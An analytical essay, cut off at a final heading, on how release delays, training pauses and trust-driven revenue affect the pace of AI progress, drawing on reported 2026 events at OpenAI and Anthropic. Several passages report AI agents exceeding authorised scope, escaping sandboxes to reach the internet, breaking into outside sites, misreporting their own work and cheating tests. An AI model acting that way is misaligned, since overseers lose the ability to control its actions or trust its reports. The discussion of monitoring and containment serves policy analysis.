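OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's staff and outside testers had access to it, and Microsoft put an early version into its Bing chatbot in February. OpenAI also kept developing other products and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Testing accounts for only part of the wait, because OpenAI also spent some of it training GPT-4 further to make it more useful. The wait may not have delayed the next model either, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5.

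Outsiders often have to guess how long a developer held a model before releasing it. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, so the gap between training and release could have been from two to nine months.

Testing periods then became shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Shorter tests got o3 to customers sooner, but would have sped up OpenAI's research only to the extent that researchers had been waiting for the results.

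At the pace of releases in 2026, a six-month test of a model would end after its successor had come out. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, GPT-6 Astra arrived nearly two months after the GPT-5.6 models became generally available. GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than eleven weeks later.

Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release to outsiders on 7 April 2026. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and one of its product heads told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Most customers therefore waited more than three months longer than Anthropic's engineers. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer by spring 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview, but it gives no sign that withholding the model from the public slowed the company's own work.

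OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 affected both release and development. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its safety framework for cyberattack ability. It expanded its tests and paused internal work with Astra unless that work met stricter security rules. On 3 September, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

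OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by "several weeks". OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay exactly. The company restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the launch. It had paused the run pending new safety and security requirements, and did not need to release the current model to customers before resuming it.

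Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond its authorised scope. For example, it would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

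Customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI went on releasing cheaper models. GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers therefore waited some weeks longer for an improvement, which may have been larger or smaller than the one they missed.

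### The growing gap between internal and public models

Delaying a model's release may not slow capability progress, because the developer's staff can use the model for AI research as soon as they have it. A two-month delay would leave the public two months further behind while the developer continues its research.

The same delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If the best internal model's time horizon doubles every six months and customers get each model two months late, the best public model can handle tasks about 79% as long as the best internal one can. If AI speeds up research until the horizon doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the public with half the internal horizon. With monthly doublings, it leaves a quarter. The gap between internal and public capabilities could therefore widen a great deal during a takeoff even if developers never spent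 longer on testing.

Customers may also get a more restricted model than staff or trusted partners, so the public can remain behind them even after a model's release. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The cybersecurity scores it published came from the testers' less restricted version. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

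A wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for outsiders to judge how close AI is to being dangerous, because they mostly know the models they can use. It also leaves more decisions to the company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

Slower deployment can still protect the public from faulty agents. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Baronchelli recommended slowing deployment until developers have addressed such risks, while continuing the research needed to understand them. But a policy that restricted only deployment would do little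 to lengthen a takeoff driven by models inside AI companies.

### How a delayed release can still slow research

A release delay can slow research indirectly by reducing revenue. If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, releasing it seven weeks late would lose the developer about 1.3% of a year's revenue. If the developer then has 1.3% less research compute for a year, software progress with λ at 0.5 slows by about 0.7%, a delay of two or three days. On the same assumptions, a seven-month wait like GPT-4's would delay progress by about eleven days.

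The 10% figure is invented, but the cases suggest that a short delay costs a developer only part of its sales. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in the meantime. The loss could be larger if customers leave for a competitor and stay there. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Constellation Research judged that OpenAI's releases had already fallen behind the pace of its rivals. But if the customers move to another leading developer, their money can pay for frontier research there, so frontier research as a whole loses less money than OpenAI does.

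Delaying a release also delays feedback from users, who find faults that benchmarks miss. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too soon and confusing answers, despite the models' impressive benchmark results. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it still had work to do.

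For AI research, feedback from a company's own staff can replace much of the feedback from the public. OpenAI used its experience of running Astra internally to design the monitoring for customers, and tested the model in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Researchers can report faults in the work that matters most for a takeoff, but they are less useful for discovering how a model fails an accountant or a nurse. Losing public feedback therefore probably slows product development more than progress at the frontier. A limited release like Mythos Preview's recovers some of that feedback, but only from participating customers.

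The Astra case is the clearest evidence that safety work before a release can take staff and compute away from research. A member of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. Among other changes, OpenAI was better isolating its training systems and strengthening the encryption of its models. But much of this work was meant to make Astra safe to develop and use inside the company, so OpenAI would have needed it even without plans for a release.

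Safeguards for customers can go on using compute long after the release. OpenAI checks for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for customers, the proportion OpenAI estimated for its internal monitoring. If all the extra chips come from research, research compute falls by a fifth, and progress slows by about 11% with λ at 0.5. That would set progress back far more than a delay of a few weeks. A developer could avoid some of this by raising prices, buying more chips or monitoring only the riskier uses, so 11% is closer to an upper limit under these assumptions than a forecast.

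Testing slows progress most directly when a model fails its tests and needs more training. A developer that has to repeat pretraining may lose months of work on a large share of its chips, but it loses much less if it can keep the pretrained base and change only the post-training.

OpenAI seems to have kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, its most expensive part. Davis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, that the company planned to investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation, which fits a repair to the post-training better than a fresh start. But OpenAI may already have been developing GPT-6.2 Astra in September, in which case the cancellation could have caused an even shorter delay.

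A quick repair may also leave the cause in place. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre collection that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily solve it. If the same dishonesty returns in the next model, the developer has to spend time fixing it again, or may release a model that has only learned to pass the tests.

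False reports also waste research time, so OpenAI had reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra even for its own use. Release testing is therefore not responsible for all the time spent on such repairs.

The dates alone do not show how much the cancellation slowed OpenAI. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents exceeded their instructions. Any slowdown that autumn could therefore have come from the training pause, the repairs or both.

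## What happens when a developer pauses training or limits internal use

The training pause in September was OpenAI's second of 2026. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and in the autumn it postponed its next pretraining run and restricted its own staff's use of a new model. Pausing or postponing training delays new models, and restricting internal use keeps a model from the researchers who would use it to build the next one. These measures are therefore more likely to slow the frontier than a delayed release, which mostly keeps a model from customers. How much they slow it depends on how the company uses its researchers and chips in the meantime.

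### OpenAI's two pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could resume.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its engineers used the time to attack and strengthen the research environments and to extend the monitoring. OpenAI did not give the dates of this pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, so at least part of the stoppage began in July.

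According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to the break-in alone. Under its safety framework, OpenAI had also committed to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level, and it thought Astra might have reached that level.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers did smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run, probably the same one, for future versions of Astra, and it released GPT-6 Astra six days later. In mid-August, many other jobs involving Astra or cyberattack skills were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so for a while the restrictions affected capability research more.

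OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without quantifying either. However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a small test and a huge training run each count as one experiment. Researchers who cannot start a large run may well do more small ones.

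The second pause is harder to date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, implying a start around 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped training several days before it told the public. If the Associated Press is right about when the decision was made, the pause lasted six days.

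The reports describe the scope of the pause loosely, as training of OpenAI's "latest" or "most powerful" models. The immediate cause seems to have been a breach inside the company. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Radar Digital traced this to a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI then resumed training in offline environments.

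Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can usually continue a paused run instead of starting again. They lose finished work only if they have to return to an earlier copy to undo something the model learned. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed, which left little time for a large restart.

OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If it pauses often enough, the effect will be similar to developing AI more slowly throughout.

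### Anthropic's pauses and limits on staff use

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2 September 2026). The pause followed two incidents the company reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute and continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

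Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Since April, it had also moved about 150 engineers from product work to security, which probably slowed its products more than its research.

Anthropic announced a different set of measures on 30 November in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some press coverage conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying the release of its latest model by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced a passage from the essay in which the six weeks apply to pretraining. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until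 January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay came before training started and did not affect the models already on sale. January is only the earliest date, and Amodei said that Anthropic could wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees into alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance the frontier.

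Amodei separately described two other "costly delays." Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting what staff could do with the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The limit on staff use bears more directly on the pace of research.

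Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Lotz, the rule covers only capability research, so safety researchers could use the new model two weeks before capability researchers do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but argues for slowing down enough to get through the current period safely.

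### Moving a date or lowering the rate

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes pausing from pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). A pause halts progress and later resumes it, while pacing means choosing how fast development goes. A pause delays later milestones. A measure that stays in force, such as a permanent shift of staff or a wait for every new model, lowers the rate of progress, so the delay keeps growing.

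Even the delay from a complete stop can shrink over time if chips keep arriving on schedule, as a head start in software can. If compute triples every year and λ is 0.5, a two-week delay shrinks to less than five days after two years. If takeoff comes within months, the delay has little time to shrink.

None of the episodes of 2026 was a complete stop. When researchers have to wait for a new model, they carry on with the old one, so they lose less than the length of the wait. If they wait d days for a model that would make them s times as fast, then

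days lost = d·(1 − 1/s)

If a model speeds up research by 30% (s = 1.3), waiting 14 days to use it delays research by about three days. If the model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays it by seven days. One three-day delay is minor, but ten in a row add up to about a month.

Simulations give similar results. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures and of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

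| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
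| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two-week wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new model. Gould and Bostock say the effect is not larger still because research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest, which is also the reason implied by the formula. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model and would share its mistakes. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and Lifland thinks the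 estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

A six-week delay in pretraining can set capability progress back by much less than six weeks because other research continues. Staff can use the reserved chips for experiments or post-training, and when the run starts in January, it benefits from six more weeks of work on training methods. The loss would have been closer to six weeks if the chips had stood idle and the researchers had been unable to work without the new model.

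The transfer of staff could slow progress more than the pretraining delay. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 people working on capabilities (an invented figure) and moved 100 of them. Christiano guessed that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by about 3%. If losing 10% slows it by as much, a year without those people would set progress back by about 11 days, several times Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay. The slowdown would end if they went back in January, and it would be smaller if AI agents could take over most of their work.

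The effect of a waiting period also depends on what it blocks and when it starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that a rule can block release, internal use, or the training of the next version. The wait can start with the first saved version of a model or with the final one. If it starts with the first, much of it may pass while the model is still in training, so the rule causes little delay. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would create an overhang of improved algorithms and lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

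### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese competitor.

Amodei's figure is compatible with Lifland's 2–3 days because they measure different things. Amodei is describing how much of its lead a company loses if a delayed training run delays the model, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI arrives. A company can lose customers and standing to a rival while the frontier hardly slows. Rivals also limit how much one company's pause can achieve. If Anthropic leads by four weeks and pauses for six, the frontier is delayed by at most four weeks, because a rival then takes the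 lead.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, valued the better security, or thought that Amodei's proposals would restrain Anthropic's competitors too.

### Reasons for doubt

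A sceptic can point out that every pause of known length was short and covered only part of the company's work, and that the companies chose what to stop and what to disclose. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as slowing some releases, and that OpenAI was also pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". Both companies soon released stronger models, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra within days of restarting its large run and Anthropic with Fable 5.2 in November.

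Anthropic's summer pause is a good reason to be wary of self-reporting. In the same Axios article of 19 August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, it had disclosed its own pause of several weeks. Unless the pause barely lasted that long, it must have been under way or only just over when the article was published.

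A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had delayed pretraining just after finishing it for one set of models, when it would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception, and a third pointed to the movement of researchers as a real sacrifice. But even without any deception, the company could have sincerely decided to wait at a time when waiting would barely slow its work.

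Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to add the serious preventative controls that still seemed to be missing.

But the arrival of a stronger model is only weak evidence that a pause had no effect. Most of the work on GPT-6 Astra came before the pause, and the model might have appeared earlier or been better without the pause. Release dates can't show whether pauses slowed progress either, because the intervals before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both include a pause, and the second also includes a cancelled model.

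### What a real estimate would need

Public benchmarks are too imprecise to detect a two-week pause. If the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves it about 8% shorter on any given day than it would otherwise have been. The choice of test tasks can easily change a measured horizon by more than that.

A developer could estimate the slowdown much better from its own records. It would need the training schedule from before the pause, to show what it would otherwise have done, and weekly figures for how many chips went to pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, safety work and customers. Regular scores for its best internal model would help to separate the two kinds of slowdown. After a one-off pause, the scores should rise as fast as before but a little later, whereas a lasting restriction should make them rise more slowly. The company would also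 have to measure how much faster its researchers work with a new model than with the previous one, since the effect of limiting staff use depends on that difference.

OpenAI may already be able to make a rough estimate of how much the wait slowed its research. It moved research to the more secure systems one workload at a time, so some teams resumed weeks before others, and their progress could be compared. The comparison would need to account for safety work moving first and for work on Astra and cyberattacks facing the strictest rules.

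Outsiders would need a way to check the dates. annawang proposes that developers file a hash of each new model, a short code computed from its exact weights, with an auditor, and start the waiting period from that day. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. If that access extended to the training schedule and the records of chip use, the evaluators could find out whether the chips meant for the November run were left idle or immediately used for other capability research.

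## Trust, adoption and the revenue that pays for compute

Safety work can also change the pace of AI progress through sales, since customers' trust brings in revenue that pays for chips. The effect can weaken at each step, so even a large change in trust may only slightly change the speed of takeoff.

### How widely firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The low figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable.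 On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026) charts the same survey by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, showing that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

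Higher estimates come from narrower groups. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) estimates that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but the figure comes from the payments company Ramp, whose data cover only part of the economy. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia.

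| Who was counted | What counted as adoption | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes, autumn 2026 | Use in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more staff, autumn 2026 | The same | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries | An executive reporting active use | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
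| Organisations in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

None of these rates measures how much work firms give to AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

A developer's revenue depends more on how much work firms do with its models than on how many firms use them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much. A census survey would have missed this growth because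 it would have counted each of them as a user in both years.

### Distrust and lack of usefulness

Most firms that avoid AI do not mention distrust as a reason. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in a census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, firms with no plans to adopt AI most often said it was "not applicable" to their business. The second most common reason was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do.

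Some of these answers may reflect distrust, since a bookkeeper who thinks AI makes up figures could reasonably call it not applicable. The answers also come from firms that buy no AI, whereas much of a developer's revenue depends on whether existing customers let AI do more kinds of work.

Firms have also adopted AI at roughly the rate they planned. At the start of 2025, about 9% of US firms expected to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption by the end of June matched this. Last winter, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months. It was still between 17% and 20% in the period to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but had passed 22% by the autumn. Unreliable products do not seem to have stopped many firms from adopting AI as planned, though distrust may have kept those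 plans modest.

Even in health care, where mistakes can be deadly, adoption has been slightly faster than average. Kent Applied puts the sector's use at 27.6% in early October, up from 18.1% eleven months earlier. But the stakes vary more by task than by industry, and a clinic can use AI to draft letters without ever letting it choose a dose.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an AI agent saves a firm v dollars when it does a task correctly and costs it L dollars when it makes a mistake that nobody catches. Using the agent pays off if its error rate is below

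v / (v + L)

If the agent saves $50 per task and a mistake costs $200, the firm gains as long as the agent fails less than 20% of the time. If a mistake costs $100,000, the agent has to fail less than once in about 2,000 tasks. An agent that isn't useful saves little per task, while a firm distrusts an agent if it expects frequent mistakes or if a mistake would cost so much that even a low error rate is unacceptable.

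With v at $50, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% makes the agent worth using on tasks where a mistake costs between $950 and $4,950. Firms would already have used it on tasks where mistakes cost less, and still would not use it where they cost more. The effect on revenue depends on how much work falls in that range, which adoption surveys do not measure.

Firms can also use a less reliable agent where an easy check catches its mistakes, as software tests often do for code. Anthropic's business users who do not write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), and a lack of such checks may help explain why they spend so little. But coding agents also process far more text per job than office assistants do, so their users would spend more even if everyone trusted both equally.

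An experiment could separate the two explanations better than a survey. Researchers would give similar firms versions of the same agent with different error rates, tell each firm its version's rate, and count the tasks each firm handed over. If a tenfold cut in errors barely changed the count, distrust would not be the main obstacle. The firms would need to use the agent for months, since people may not trust a stated error rate until their own experience confirms it.

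### Who pays when an agent fails

A firm that could insure itself against an agent's mistakes would not need to trust the agent as much. If one task in 10,000 ends in a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $10 per task. An insurer could charge a little more than that, and the firm could use the agent wherever the agent saved more than the premium. Halving the error rate would halve the expected loss, so safety work that demonstrably made failures rarer would lower premiums and lead firms to use agents more.

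This works well when failures are independent, as house fires mostly are. But thousands of firms may run the same model, and a single flaw could make it fail for all of them in the same week. An insurer then needs enough capital to pay everyone at once, and may charge much more than the expected loss or refuse to cover the risk.

Anthropic faces an extreme version of this problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its share-offering prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning concerns disasters, and insurers could still cover smaller losses, such as those from an incorrect invoice. When a loss is uninsured, the customer, the developer or the victims bear it. A hospital or a power company has more reason to worry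 about this than a marketing agency, so a shortage of insurance would mostly hold back the uses where distrust is already strongest.

### From revenue to chips

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly even though its models still made mistakes and sometimes cheated. Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 over the same period, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). General distrust may have held back sales, but Anthropic still had one of the fastest expansions of any company.

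A large part of this revenue went to research. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion (about 15% of revenue) on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion (about 60%) on computing and infrastructure to develop future models.

Tully also finds that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in that half-year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it had used a net total of about $10 billion of outside money, less than its revenue from a single recent quarter.

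Outside finance matters more for the chips Anthropic will use later. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that these cover about two decades. That would average about $45 billion a year, though the payments may be uneven. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Suppliers have more reason to sign contracts of this size with a company that has a large reserve.

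The suppliers use outside money too. In Anthropic's usual arrangement, a cloud company pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and recovers the money over years. Google, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The share of compute paid for by revenue therefore depends on whether one looks at Anthropic's accounts or its suppliers'. Customers paid for nearly all the compute Anthropic used in early 2026, but investors and lenders may have paid for much of the hardware before any customer used it.

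Under Anthropic's contracts, a loss of trust would reduce its revenue long before it reduced the supply of chips. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. But it cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of infrastructure deals that Tully examined, so it would have to pay for the chips even if customers left. If it went bankrupt, other developers could rent them.

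Anthropic's third quarter shows that compute follows revenue only loosely in the short run. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the quarter before. Revenue was 40% below the $28 billion it would have reached if growth had stayed at 144%. Yet Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose by almost $7 billion between the October prospectus and its update a week later.

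Extra revenue also buys less compute in the short term than one might expect. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which was the main reason it made an operating loss. It says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. If every developer has more money and chip factories are already at full capacity, much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

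### What a loss of revenue does to the schedule

Suppose a fraction s of next year's compute budget comes from revenue, and distrust reduces revenue by a fraction x. If nothing replaces the lost money, the budget falls by s·x. If compute otherwise grows by a factor g each year, the developer reaches any given level of compute later by

delay in months = −12·ln(1 − s·x) / ln(g)

If half the budget comes from revenue and sales fall by 10%, the budget falls by 5%. If compute triples every year, as in the earlier examples, growth makes up the difference in 0.6 months, or about 17 days. The table gives the delay for other values of s and x.

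| Share of the budget from revenue | Revenue 10% lower | Revenue 30% lower | Revenue 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 months | 0.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 0.6 months | 1.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 100% | 1.2 months | 3.9 months | 7.6 months |

If compute only doubled each year, the delays would be about 60% longer. These are delays in compute, and they lead to equal delays in capability only if compute growth sets the long-run pace of progress.

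The calculation assumes a one-off drop, after which the budget grows as fast as before. If distrust instead made the budget grow 5% less every year, the 17 days would recur each year and add up to almost three months after five years.

It also assumes that the developer cuts its compute budget by the full amount of the loss, which a rich company does not have to do. At the third-quarter rate, a 10% loss of revenue would cost Anthropic about $6.8 billion a year. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it sold more shares in November. It could cover such a loss for years without buying fewer chips, as long as investors expected sales to recover.

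Investors might not expect that, and if distrust also cuts outside finance by a fraction y, the budget falls by s·x + (1 − s)·y. Suppose revenue falls by 10% and investors, fearing worse, cut their funding by 30%. With s at one half, the budget is 20% smaller and the delay is about two and a half months instead of 17 days. Investors' expectations can therefore matter more than current sales, especially for a company whose commitments assume rapid growth. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it must increase its revenue quickly to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

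The same formula gives the gain from greater trust. If more dependable agents raised revenue by 50%, and s were again one half, the budget would be 25% larger and the developer would get its compute about two and a half months earlier, provided it could buy the chips at the usual price.

For the frontier as a whole, x should include only money that leaves AI, because customers who switch to another leading developer still help pay for frontier research.

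Timing also limits trust's effect on compute. New data centres take years to build, so revenue lost today mostly reduces chip supply some years from now. Anthropic warns in the updated prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If takeoff comes that soon, developers will go through it largely with chips they have already ordered, and customers' trust will have had most of its effect before it begins.

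### Whether safety sells

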